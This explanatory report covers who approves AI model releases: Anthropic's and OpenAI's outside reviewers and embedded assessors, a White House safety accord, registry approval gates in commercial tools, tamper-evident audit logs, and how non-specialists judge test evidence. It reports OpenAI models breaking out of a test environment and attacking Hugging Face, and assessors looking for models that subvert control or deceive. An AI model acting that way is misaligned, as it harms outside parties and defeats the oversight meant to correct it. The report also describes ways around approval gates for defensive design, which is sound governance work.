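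Anthropic says it wants to be accountable for its decisions but cannot publish all of its evidence, because some of it would help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets. An evaluator such as METR can read that evidence and tell the public what it implies. The redaction rule is important because if METR concluded that a safeguard was weak and Anthropic removed the reasons, readers would have to trust METR much as they previously had to trust Anthropic.

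Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a separate procedure for external review of risk reports. Reviewers receive a nearly unredacted report. They must keep details such as the model's architecture and size confidential, but may otherwise publish what they like. They also tell readers whether Anthropic's redactions are reasonable and whether any redacted passage matters to their disagreements with the company.

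Anthropic must hold such a review only when the report covers a model that crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits so much that readers could not judge the conclusions. The trust can also request a review at other times, and it approves the reviewers.

External review may come too late to affect a release. Anthropic sends reviewers the report within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and asks them for public comments within 30 days. The comments could arrive up to 37 days after the board receives the report, and the board normally receives it only after the two executives have approved it. Anthropic intends to work towards finishing external reviews before the board's review.

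OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessor to delay publication.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of the company's staff will spend four months at OpenAI. They will look for signs, during training, testing and use inside OpenAI, that models try to subvert the methods used to align or control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project on site to find out how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

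Apollo also obtained the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, a right it considers essential. If OpenAI withheld some records from the team, Apollo could tell readers that its conclusions rested on incomplete evidence. Without that right, readers might mistake a short, reassuring report for the result of a full investigation.

These terms disappointed some observers because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI admitted them voluntarily. But he argues that the agreements do not meet Altman's pledge of 12 September and worries that the company is retreating from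 it.

The type of access matters because some dangers appear long before a release. Outside testers used to examine mainly the final checkpoint, the saved copy of a model that a company is about to release. In 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A company may also use a model internally for months before selling it. Requiring approval at release addresses neither danger, even if an outsider makes the final decision.

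Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to serve as a check on it, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

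Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had cited the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks as a precedent. The comparison holds for access but not for authority, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. The terms Anthropic announced do not answer the point about revocation that Gyges had made a month earlier, in September. METR probably has some protection, because Anthropic would look bad if it ended the arrangement straight after a critical report, but that protection is much weaker than a legal right to stay.

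### What the White House accord requires

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the two-page document calls for four layers of control at companies that train and deploy the most advanced models.

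Each company should first have internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. These should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and ensure that models do not break into outside systems. An internal team then checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls. Finally, an independent board committee receives reports from all these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

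The auditor's task therefore differs from Ben's. An auditor with this job at the benefits agency would ask whether the approval gate really blocks unapproved versions and whether anyone follows up on Ben's comments. She might never form an opinion on version 7. Her work is useful because a careful review achieves little if an engineer can skip it, but she is not approving a release. The four layers give neither the auditor nor the internal team the power to stop a release.

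The accord set no dates, but the White House announced deadlines after a meeting on 3 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. By 31 December 2026, the companies are to form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how they will put the controls in place. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls. They "will aim" to have the board committee meet by that date to review compliance.

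Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no set date to finish. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor whose first report might come a year later. OpenAI already says its four assessors fulfill the accord, which Mowshowitz finds plausible. The deadline may therefore change little at OpenAI or Anthropic, but more at signatories without outside assessors.

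The accord creates no legal requirements, although its text says governments might eventually turn the measures into law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

### Approvers with a reason to say yes

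The people who approve a release also profit from it, since a new model brings in customers and a delay may send them to a competitor. This conflict of interest is much larger than Ana's attachment to version 7. The evidence about severe risks is also often uncertain, so an executive can honestly interpret it in the company's favor.

The history of Anthropic's policy somewhat supports the objection. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it no longer promises to meet the industry-wide standard alone. A company that writes its own approval rules can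 also relax them, and changes to the current policy require approval from Anthropic's board but not from anyone outside the company.

Anthropic replies that a pause by one company might make the world less safe. If careful developers stopped while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic considers this likely enough to prepare for, but does not claim that it has happened yet. It still promises to delay a highly capable model in some circumstances, for example if it has a significant lead and cannot make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained.

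This reply may be right, but it does not remove the conflict of interest. Every company can say the same about its rivals, and the reasoning always favours releasing the model. Outsiders also cannot easily check it, because it depends on what would happen after a pause that nobody has tried. Anthropic seems to recognise the danger, since this is the argument for which it requires approval from the board and the trust.

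Anthropic partly agrees with its critics about the remedy. It writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate. This would give outsiders the authority that METR lacks. Until such bodies exist, Anthropic offers published risk reports and outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company.

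There is some evidence that company approvers can act against their commercial interest. The Next Web reports that in early August 2026 OpenAI slowed work on its next model after finding that the model's cyber capabilities had reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI's framework calls for this kind of restraint, which presumably hurt the company commercially. But OpenAI had split up its preparedness team only weeks earlier, and it has not said who made the decision. Its leadership may have accepted advice it disliked, or it may have wanted to slow down anyway after the attack on Hugging Face. Accepting unwelcome advice would be much better evidence that the Safety Advisory Group has real influence. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing what the group recommended.

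## How a model registry turns an approval into a deployment

Approval by an official or a chief executive changes nothing on a server until the new files replace the old ones. At the benefits agency, the model registry connects the approval to that replacement. When Chitra changes version 7's status to approved, the deployment software copies the files. Whether caseworkers get the model she approved depends on how that software works, and commercial products differ considerably.

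### Amazon's three statuses

Amazon SageMaker is a service from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, for building and running models. Its registry gives each model version one of three statuses: pending manual approval, approved or rejected. The approval gate is therefore a state machine, meaning that each version always has one of these statuses and moves between them by fixed rules. AWS also supplies project templates, which are ready-made pipelines for training and deploying models. AWS's *Update the Approval Status of a Model* lists four valid status changes and what each triggers in those templates.

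| Move | What the template does | Effect for version 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Pending to approved | Starts deploying that version | Version 7 begins to replace version 6 |
| Pending to rejected | Nothing | Version 6 stays in service |
| Rejected to approved | Starts deploying that version | Chitra has changed her mind, and version 7 begins to replace version 6 |
| Approved to rejected | Starts deploying the latest version still approved | Version 6 begins to replace version 7 |

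The last move combines withdrawal and rollback, so Chitra does not have to remember which version came before or ask an engineer to find the old files. But it restores a sound version only if the old statuses are accurate. Suppose Ben found a fault in version 6 a week after version 7 replaced it, and nobody marked version 6 as rejected because it was no longer in use. If Chitra later rejected version 7, the template would redeploy the faulty version 6. The agency should therefore mark a bad version as rejected even after retiring it.

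None of the four moves switches the classifier off. If versions 6 and 7 share a faulty preprocessing file, rejecting version 7 only replaces it with version 6, which has the same fault, and an engineer would have to shut the service down separately. None of the moves returns a version to pending either. If Ben wants two weeks to investigate a complaint, Chitra has to either leave version 7 approved or reject it.

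AWS's *Staging Construct for your Model Lifecycle* describes a second layer that helps with this, in which each stage, such as development or production, has its own status. The ready-made statuses in AWS's *Set up Staging Construct Examples* include "OnHold", which would suit Ben's investigation. AWS can send a notification when a stage changes, but the agency would have to decide what its own software does in response.

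After version 7 is approved in the registry, the template deploys it to staging, a test environment, and waits for a second approval before caseworkers can use it. According to AWS's *Use SageMaker AI-Provided Project Templates*, an MLOps engineer, who looks after the systems that run models, must approve the model before it goes to production. The automatic test before that step, as AWS describes it, checks only whether the staging service is running. The engineer can reasonably confirm that the deployment works but cannot repeat Ben's review.

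The second approval also slows down a withdrawal. When Chitra rejects version 7, the pipeline starts to deploy version 6, but that deployment presumably has to wait for the engineer's approval too. If she rejects version 7 just before a three-day weekend and nobody is on call, version 7 will keep scoring claims until the engineer returns. At 200 flagged claims a month, about 20 more claimants would be flagged in that time.

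### DataRobot reviews events

In Amazon's registry, the approval status belongs to a model version. DataRobot, which sells software for building and running models, attaches reviews to events instead. Its *Deployment approval policies* lists the events an administrator can make subject to review, including creating or deleting a deployment, replacing its model, changing its status and deleting its monitoring data. It makes sense to review the deletion of monitoring data, since someone might do it to hide version 7's mistakes.

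A deployment's importance can determine which events need review. The person who deploys the model labels it critical, high, moderate or low, based on factors such as the number of predictions and the possible financial impact. The administrator then decides which levels need review. If the agency reviews everything above low, Ana can avoid a review by labelling version 7 low. A policy can also require review when the importance level changes, but that would not catch a label that was wrong from the start. Banks have the same problem when they judge which models are immaterial. The agency could avoid this problem by reviewing every new deployment, whatever its label, and using importance only to decide which later changes need review.

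A policy can also name the groups of users it applies to. DataRobot's *Approval workflows* explains that the same action triggers a review for a user in a listed group but not for a user outside those groups. A contractor whom nobody had added to a listed group could therefore replace the model without review.

DataRobot's *Approval process* states that a new deployment marked "NEEDS APPROVAL" can still make predictions, although the company recommends contacting an administrator first. Predictions made after approval carry an "APPROVED" mark in the data returned with them. The agency could enforce approval by having the caseworkers' software refuse any score without the mark.

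In DataRobot, changes to an existing deployment wait for approval. The deployment's owner chooses whether DataRobot applies an approved change immediately or the owner applies it by hand. If Ana owns the deployment and chooses to apply changes by hand, she might apply a change in June that Chitra approved in January, when the incoming claims looked quite different. An expiry date on the approval would prevent this.

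### Databricks stops the pipeline and waits

In Amazon SageMaker's templates an approval starts the pipeline, but in *MLflow 3 deployment jobs*, a feature from the data and AI software company Databricks, the pipeline starts as soon as someone registers a new version. It evaluates version 7, displays the results and checks for a tag that marks the version as approved. The first run always fails at this step because the tag doesn't exist yet. When Chitra clicks "Approve", Databricks adds the tag and resumes the job, which then deploys the model. The feature is in public preview, and Databricks calls the approval step experimental.

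An advantage of this design is that a model is not deployed if nobody responds to the approval request. An organisation can also require several approvals, for example separate tags from its legal and security teams, and make the deployment job wait for both.

The design handles withdrawn approvals less well. The job checks the tag only when it runs, so version 7 would stay in service if Chitra removed the tag a month later. Amazon's templates, by contrast, respond to a rejection. If the tag stays in place, anyone with permission to run the job can use the old approval to deploy version 7 again a year later.

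### What an approval record must hold

An "approved" status is enough to start a deployment, but not to settle a dispute a year later. If a claimant challenges an investigation, the agency will need to know which files produced the score and whether Chitra had accepted their use on that kind of claim.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a similar invented case. A bank's mortgage assistant recommends an unsuitable product, and months later investigators want to know which version was live, with which settings, and who had approved it. The answers are scattered across training records, deployment logs, configuration files and emails. The paper proposes an audit trail, a single chronological log of both human decisions and technical events such as training runs.

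An approval entry in this log records who made the decision, why, and what it applies to. It also lists any constraints, such as permitted user groups, and refers to the supporting evidence. If someone lets a model skip a normal control, the log records a waiver with its own limits, so that a federal chief AI officer's waiver, for example, doesn't look like an ordinary approval.

In the common format that Ojewale and colleagues propose, every entry has fields for the time, the actor and the model's identifier, but none specifically for the hash of the model's files. The hash can appear in a separate technical entry, such as the one for the model's registration. An investigator would then have to trust that the identifier referred to the same files in that entry and in the approval. Putting the hash in the approval itself seems safer. One hash is enough if it is the hash of a manifest, which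 lists the model's files with the hash of each.

An adequate record for version 7 might look like this. All the details are invented, and the hashes are shortened.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Fraud classifier, version 7 |
| Manifest hash | 9c41…e07b, for the weights, preprocessing and configuration files |
| Serving software | Software package with hash 52da…1f96 |
| Evidence seen | Ana's test report, hash 7be0…43ac: version 7 caught 85 per cent of known frauds. Ben's review, hash d318…90f5: it flags disabled claimants twice as often as others |
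| Decision and reason | Approved for limited use. It catches more fraud than version 6, but nobody has yet explained the gap that Ben found |
| Approver | Chitra, head of the benefits programme |
| Time | 12 October 2026, 15:40 |
| Conditions | Nobody suspends a payment because of a score alone. Ben reports the flag rate for disabled claimants every month |
| Permitted scope | New claims in the northern district, with a threshold of 0.80 |
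| Expiry | 12 April 2027, or as soon as any listed file changes |

The permitted scope is needed to detect a deployment that goes beyond what was approved. If an engineer deployed version 7 in every district, the registry would still list it as approved and every hash would match, but the scope would show that Chitra had never agreed to deploy it that widely.

The evidence needs hashes too. Suppose Ana finds a mistake in her report a week after the approval and uploads a corrected version under the same title. Without a hash, an investigator would probably assume that Chitra had read the corrected report. SageMaker has fields for hashes of reports on a model's quality and bias, so the agency would not have to build this part itself.

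SageMaker could also hold much of the rest, but someone has to enter it. An approval note can be up to 1,024 characters long, according to AWS's *UpdateModelPackage*. AWS's *ModelPackage* allows up to 50 extra fields of 256 characters each, and a 256-bit hash takes up only 64 characters. The standard fields also show who last modified the version and when. That person may not be the approver, since Ana could correct a spelling mistake in the description the day after Chitra's decision. To find the approver, an investigator should look in the history of approval events that AWS provides with its stages.

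A record is of little use if Ana can edit it afterwards. Ojewale and colleagues therefore link the entries in a hash chain, in which each entry's hash covers its own contents and the hash of the entry before:

hash of entry *n* = SHA-256(contents of entry *n* + hash of entry *n* − 1)

If someone changes entry 12, its hash, computed with a standard algorithm such as SHA-256, no longer matches. They can recalculate that hash, but then entry 13 no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log. An auditor finds the break by recalculating the chain from the start.

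This check catches a partial edit. Ojewale and colleagues write that it would reveal whether anyone had altered or truncated the log, but a simple chain does not show that entries are missing from the end, because the remaining entries still fit together. If the last entry recorded Chitra's rejection of version 7, someone could delete it and the log would still pass. Someone with full control of the log could also rewrite an early entry and recalculate everything after it. Ojewale and colleagues suggest adding signatures or registering the log with an outside timestamping service. Even sending the latest hash to an auditor every evening would expose most such changes.

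The paper includes a small working version of the log, which suggests that the software is not hard to build. The paper does not test whether people approve models more carefully when they know the log will record their reasons.

### New files under an approved name

Gates often fail because the approval is tied to a name, and the files under that name later change. Suppose a script retrains the classifier every night and saves the weights to the same storage path. Chitra approves version 7 on Monday, and the registry records the path. By Tuesday, the path holds new weights that Ben has never tested. If the deployment software fetches whatever is at that path, caseworkers will get weights that Chitra never approved.

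A SageMaker model package can specify a model by its storage path alone. AWS's *ModelPackageContainerDefinition* has a field for an ETag, an identifier that normally changes when the file does, but that field is optional. According to AWS, the path can also be a prefix, and SageMaker then uses every stored object whose name begins with it. An approval of "fraud/v7/" would therefore cover any file someone later added to that folder.

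The software around the model has the same weakness. It is packaged as a container image, which AWS lets customers identify by a tag or a digest. A tag is a name, such as "stable", that an engineer can usually move to a different image, while a digest is a hash of the image. Microsoft's guide to Databricks gives another example, in which a deployment system can put a model version into service by giving it the alias "Champion". Servers can then always use that alias to load the current version, but anyone who can move the alias can change which version they load.

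The approval should therefore apply to a hash, and the gate should compare that hash with the files it is about to deploy. Sample gates may not do this. The example code in Databricks' *approval* only checks whether the version's tag is "approved", so it relies on the registry to keep the files unchanged.

### When nobody reviews the request

DataRobot lets an administrator choose what happens to a request that nobody has reviewed by a deadline. The software can cancel the request, approve it or do nothing. Suppose the agency sets it to approve requests after seven days, and Ben and Chitra are both away for two weeks. The software then approves version 7, although neither of them has opened Ana's report.

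When an administrator deletes an approval policy, DataRobot immediately applies the policy's automatic action to every deployment still awaiting approval. It warns the administrator first, but if that action is approval, someone who only meant to remove an old policy could still approve a dozen deployments.

Cancelling an unreviewed request is the safer choice for a new model, but it can do harm when the request is meant to fix something. If Ana asks to replace version 7 because it is flagging the wrong people, cancelling her request leaves the faulty version in service. The agency could cancel unreviewed requests to launch a model and send unreviewed requests to withdraw one to a second approver.

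Some organisations deliberately automate approval. AWS notes that customers can write code to set a version's status based on its test results, and according to Microsoft's guide, Databricks recommends automating deployment where possible, with appropriate checks and tests. This makes sense for a model that changes daily and whose mistakes do little harm, such as one that ranks help pages. For version 7, a rule could check that the classifier still catches 80 per cent of known frauds, but a person would have to decide whether the gap for disabled claimants is acceptable. If approval is automated, the record should name the rule and the person who accepted it, or a later reader may assume that someone reviewed each version.

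### Routes around the registry

SageMaker will deploy a version from the registry only if its status is approved, according to AWS's *CreateModelPackage*. But it does not require a model to come from the registry. AWS's *ContainerDefinition*, which covers the step that creates a model for deployment, lists the registry name as optional and allows a storage path instead. An engineer with the right permissions could therefore deploy weights that never had an approval status. Whoever registers a version can also set its status in the same step, so Ana could register version 7 as already approved unless permissions prevent it.

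Sometimes an approval gate exists but nobody has set it up to block deployment. Dataiku, another seller of AI software, lets customers block unapproved models, ask for confirmation before deploying them, or deploy everything without checking. The last option is the default, according to Dataiku's *Deployment Governance policies*. Dataiku's *Sign-off process* says that deployment may still be possible even after a final approver has rejected a model. Chitra could complete every step of a review without realising that her decision had no effect on the servers. The easiest way to find out is to reject a harmless test model and then try to deploy it.

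Ojewale and colleagues suggest a rule for high-risk systems that the log must contain a relevant approval before any entry for a completed deployment. An auditor could use this rule to search for deployments that nobody had approved. This search would miss a deployment that bypassed both the registry and the log, so the agency should also look for an approval for each model running on its servers.

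### Settings changed after approval

Hashing the three files protects version 7's threshold only if the service reads the threshold from the configuration file. SageMaker also lets an engineer set environment variables, which are named values that the software reads when it starts. If the service took its threshold from an environment variable, the engineer could lower it without changing an approved file. The approval record would have to list such settings or include a hash of them.

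The registry entry may also change. In SageMaker, the request that updates a version's status can also supply a new storage path, container image and environment variables. AWS's reference page does not state whether SageMaker restricts these changes after approval, so the agency should test this before relying on the entry.

Amazon's deployment pipeline also starts when an engineer changes the deployment code, even if nobody has approved a new model. Version 7 would keep its approved status, and the only remaining check before production would be the MLOps engineer's approval. In a small team, that engineer may be the person who changed the code.

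Requiring a new approval for every change would be safe but tiresome. Ojewale and colleagues want the log to capture settings that materially affect behaviour, such as a language model's prompts, but not "every low-level knob". As with OMB's test for a significant modification, someone has to judge whether each change is material, usually the engineer making the change. The agency could instead set the registry to create version 8, with a pending status, whenever a listed file or setting changes, and let Ben decide how much of his review to repeat.

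## What non-developers are shown, and how well they judge it

An approval record can prove that Chitra accepted version 7 after receiving Ana's test report and Ben's review, but not that she understood either. She relies on the documents she is given, and on her own and Ben's ability to notice when they describe a model that should not be deployed.

### What an approver should receive

Hospitals have had to decide what to show the doctors and managers who approve clinical software. Duke Health's *Real-World Readiness Checkpoint* (2024), a draft form from a hospital system in North Carolina, begins with a short summary that recommends whether to go ahead and explains why. The summary weighs risks against benefits, including the effects of false positives (alarms about healthy patients) and false negatives (sick patients the tool misses). The suggested evidence includes results on new patients,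 a check against a small but representative set of patient records, and an account of missing data. Duke also lists screenshots and training materials, presumably because a user can misread a correct answer.

Duke's list also includes criteria for updating or retiring the tool. It makes sense to settle these before deployment. If Chitra agrees now to withdraw version 7 when fewer than 30 per cent of flagged claims turn out to be fraudulent, it will be harder for anyone to argue next year that 28 per cent is good enough.

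*Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers*, a paper on heart disease tools, recommends that the approving body also specify prohibited uses and name an owner. Version 7's intended use is choosing which claims an investigator opens. A prohibited use might be ranking claimants for home visits. Ben never tested that use, but a busy manager could easily think of it once the scores exist.

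Chitra also needs a comparison with the current process. Without knowing that version 6 misses 25 per cent of frauds, she may think a classifier that misses 15 per cent is poor. She needs to be told about known failures too, such as unreliable scores for people who changed jobs during the year.

Real documentation often falls short of this. Many developers publish a model card, a short document about a model's purpose, performance and limits. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) cites earlier research that found many models on Hugging Face lack comprehensive documentation. A separate analysis of how 256 cards dealt with ethics found that the most common themes were risky behaviour, intended uses and ways to reduce risk. But a card can describe a risk without giving even a rough frequency, which Chitra needs to weigh that risk.

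### From precision and recall to people

Suppose Ana reports that, at the 0.80 threshold, version 7 has a precision of 42.5 per cent (the share of flagged claims that are fraudulent) and a recall of 85 per cent (the share of fraudulent claims that the classifier flags). To turn these percentages into numbers of people, Chitra also needs to know how common fraud is. In this invented example, 1 per cent of claims are fraudulent, so a month's claims, about 10,000, include 100 frauds and 9,900 honest claims.

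- Frauds caught: 100 × 0.85 = 85
- Frauds missed: 100 − 85 = 15
- Claims flagged: 85 ÷ 0.425 = 200
- Honest claimants flagged: 200 − 85 = 115

The same arithmetic gives Chitra her other options.

| Per 10,000 claims | Version 6 | Version 7 at 0.80 | Version 7 at 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 31% | 42.5% | 11% |
| Recall | 75% | 85% | 95% |
| Claims flagged | 240 | 200 | 900 |
| Frauds caught | 75 | 85 | 95 |
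| Frauds missed | 25 | 15 | 5 |
| Honest claimants flagged | 165 | 115 | 805 |

At a threshold of 0.80, version 7 catches more frauds than version 6 and flags fewer honest claimants, so on these figures it is clearly the better choice. Choosing the threshold is harder. Lowering it to 0.60 would catch 10 more frauds and send 690 more honest claimants to an investigator, or 69 for each extra fraud. If an investigation takes three hours, the agency would need about 13 more full-time investigators. Ana can supply these figures, but she can't tell from the data whether catching one more fraud justifies investigating 69 honest people. Chitra has to decide that, and the answer depends partly on whether payments stop during an investigation.

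A truthful test report can still mislead Chitra. Because fraud is rare, developers often test on a sample that contains far more of it than real life does. Suppose Ana tests version 7 on 1,000 fraudulent claims and 1,000 honest ones. It flags 850 of the fraudulent claims and about 12 of the honest ones, so its precision in the test is almost 99 per cent. In service, at the same threshold, its precision is 42.5 per cent, because there are 99 honest claims for every fraudulent one. From the test result, Chitra would expect one or two of every hundred people flagged to be honest, but nearly 60 would be. She can avoid this mistake by asking how many fraudulent and honest claims the classifier is expected to flag in an ordinary month.

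Ben's finding that version 7 flags disabled claimants twice as often as others also has to be converted into rates for honest claimants. If disabled people make 2,500 of the 10,000 claims, the classifier flags 80 of them and 120 of the other 7,500. If fraud is equally common in both groups and version 7 catches the same share of it in each, about 21 of the 80 and 64 of the 120 are frauds. Version 7 therefore flags 59 of the 2,475 honest disabled claimants and 56 of the 7,425 other honest claimants, which makes an honest disabled claimant about three times as likely as another honest claimant to face an investigation. Even if fraud were twice as common among disabled claimants, version 7 would flag honest disabled claimants about twice as often as other honest claimants.

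All of these figures assume that past investigators found every fraud. An undiscovered fraud appears in Ana's data as an honest claim, so version 7 probably misses more than 15 frauds, and a few of the 115 claimants recorded as honest may have committed fraud.

### Whether non-specialists notice a faulty model

Most of the experiments that bear on Chitra's task test explanations, usually charts that show which inputs pushed a model towards an answer, but they measure different things. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues argued that researchers can't measure interpretability directly, only its effects on people. They chose three: whether people can predict what a model will do, how far they depart from its advice, and whether they detect its errors. An approver mostly needs to detect errors, and a chart that helps someone predict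 a model's answers may not help with that.

Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, tested people more like Chitra than Ana. They recruited 818 adults online, about three-quarters of whom were beginners in machine learning or knew nothing about it. Each participant saw seven scenarios in which a model recommended granting or refusing a loan, with a chart explaining each recommendation. The standard model favoured men, because in its training data 31 per cent of men and only 11 per cent of women qualified for loans. One scenario showed a man and a woman who differed only in gender but received different recommendations.

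The first 438 participants used six kinds of chart. People understood the model much better when the chart stated the size and direction of each input's effect (an average score of about 39) than when they had to infer them (about 23). Those who understood the model better also trusted it somewhat less (a correlation of −0.28), apparently because they were more likely to see that it was biased. This suggests that a clear presentation can make an untrained person warier of a bad model, which is encouraging for non-developer approval.

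In follow-up experiments, the researchers changed one thing at a time. Making the model fairer raised trust by 0.44 standard deviations. Redesigning the chart so that people perceived less bias also raised trust, by 0.19 standard deviations, even though the model was just as unfair as before. Ana might pick a chart like that just because it looks tidier. The agency could avoid this problem by choosing its chart format before anyone sees the results.

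How well participants thought they understood the model also correlated only weakly with how well they did (0.33), so Chitra's feeling that she understands version 7 is weak evidence that she does. A better check would be to show her ten past claims and ask her to predict which ones the classifier flags.

This experiment was easier than a real review in at least two ways. The researchers asked participants directly whether the model included potentially discriminating factors, and they showed them the revealing pair of applicants. Nobody does that for Chitra, and Ben has to think of comparing disabled claimants with others, then find the claims to compare.

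Other studies give further reasons to doubt that an explanation is enough:

- *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments in which people learned to predict an image classifier's answers. In one, 242 participants studied a classifier that the researchers had biased, so that knowing a husky from a wolf was little help in predicting it. Uninformative explanations left people worse at the task than no explanation at all.
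- Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,000 participants to work out the answers of models that specialists usually consider easy to interpret. Accuracy fell as the number of steps in the calculation rose.
- *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reviews earlier user studies. In one, explanations of single predictions had no significant effect on trust compared with showing only the model's confidence. In another, non-experts said they wanted to ask their own questions and to see explanations for particular subgroups.

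The agency could meet that last request with little effort by having Ben sit with Chitra while she reads the evidence. Participants in these experiments never had to approve or refuse a model based on a full packet of test results. The findings support using clear charts and stating effects, but they don't show how often someone like Chitra would approve a bad version.

### Duke's review of clinical algorithms

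Duke Health's Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support (ABCDS) Oversight program shows how a larger organisation can review algorithms. According to Duke AI Health's *New Requirements For Algorithms that Involve Patient Care at Duke*, staff must register every electronic algorithm that may affect patient care, including formulas that doctors agreed on from experience. OMB's rule and the bank guidance would mostly leave out such formulas.

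Duke Health has checkpoints at four stages: design, selection or development; testing; demonstration; and deployment. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*, a systematic review, explains that developers first measure a model's performance on past patients. A "silent evaluation" follows, in which the model runs on current patients but nobody acts on its output.

The benefits agency could copy this by letting version 7 score new claims for two months while investigators kept using version 6. Ben would see how many people version 7 flags in an ordinary month. If investigators also checked a sample of the claims that only version 7 had flagged, he would learn that its precision is far below 99 per cent.

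The committee has far more expertise than Chitra. Duke AI Health's *The ABCDS Oversight Committee* lists doctors, nurses, a biostatistician, a university lawyer and the head of the research ethics review office. Three subcommittees handle regulation, evaluation, and implementation and monitoring. Several members are senior enough to have the standing that bank regulators expect of people providing effective challenge. The roster lists no patient representative, although *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* suggests including patients' or the public's views where the use warrants it.

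Bedoya, Economou-Zavlanos and colleagues (2022) reported in *A framework for the oversight and local deployment* that the program was managing 52 models. To judge the reviews, we would also need to know how many models the committee refused, sent back or retired. In *Publications*, Duke Health credits its later evaluation guide with making algorithms safer, more effective and fairer, but gives no figures.

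In *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe Scout, a tool their institute at Duke built to answer questions about a patient's records. In a randomised trial in late 2025, Scout cut task time by 37.6 per cent with no meaningful loss of accuracy. A four-month security review followed, and on 27 April 2026 Duke's compliance office and the ABCDS committee confirmed the tool. In July Duke opened it to 8,306 accounts. The committee's earlier roster includes one of the paper's authors, who belongs to the institute that built Scout. If he was still a member in April, the decision could have been fully independent only if he stood aside.

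Two faults found that spring show how much detection depends on who reviews the system. In April, clinicians testing Scout's summaries for patients leaving hospital found that it sometimes misread descriptions of doses and added them up wrongly. The results looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew how clinicians write their notes could spot the mistake. The developers instructed Scout to copy medication details word for word and never calculate a dose. In May, after the committee's confirmation, the developers themselves found a rare failure that could in principle let Scout answer without any supporting evidence.

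A clinician was the right person to catch the first fault, and an engineer was the right person to catch the second. Ben, a statistician, might miss the equivalent of the dose error in version 7. For example, if seasonal workers report several months' income at once, their honest claims could look suspicious, and an experienced caseworker would know why. The agency should therefore add a caseworker to the review, preferably one who did not label the training data.

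Duke also matches the amount of evidence to the number of people who will rely on a result. Users can save an instruction to Scout as a reusable task, which needs more testing if more people will use it.

| Users of the saved task | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| One | None beyond Scout's own approval; the user checks every output |
| About 1 to 5 | More than 85% success on accuracy, completeness and relevance, in at least 5 patient cases |
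| About 6 to 20 | At least 30 evaluated runs, with safety also assessed; training material; central review |
| Everyone eligible | Governance approval, with continuing automated checks |

By early August 2026, users had saved 752 tasks, and two of these had completed approval for the whole health system. Many authors had probably never asked for wider use, so the small number of approvals does not imply a high refusal rate.

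The required samples are small. With five cases, "more than 85 per cent" means that all five must succeed, and a task that fails one time in five would still meet that threshold about a third of the time. A task that makes a dangerous error once in 20 runs would complete 30 runs without one about a fifth of the time. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has independently validated the thresholds. They seem reasonable for stopping obviously bad tasks from spreading, provided that users keep checking the output.

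*AEGIS*, a competing framework for medical AI, relies less on committees and uses numerical thresholds to sort models into approval, conditional approval, clinical review or rejection. Thresholds are faster and more consistent, but someone still has to choose them. A threshold for dose errors, for example, would have been little use before a clinician noticed such errors.

### The case against outside approval

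Software engineers have good reason to be sceptical of approval boards. *Streamlining change approval*, from DORA, a research program that surveys software teams, reports that teams delivered software more slowly when a senior manager or a change advisory board (a group outside the team) had to approve their changes. DORA found no evidence that more formal outside review was associated with fewer failed changes. The main figures come from its 2019 report, and *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*, a blog post from Octopus Deploy, which sells deployment software, quotes the same result from DORA's 2014 to 2017 surveys.

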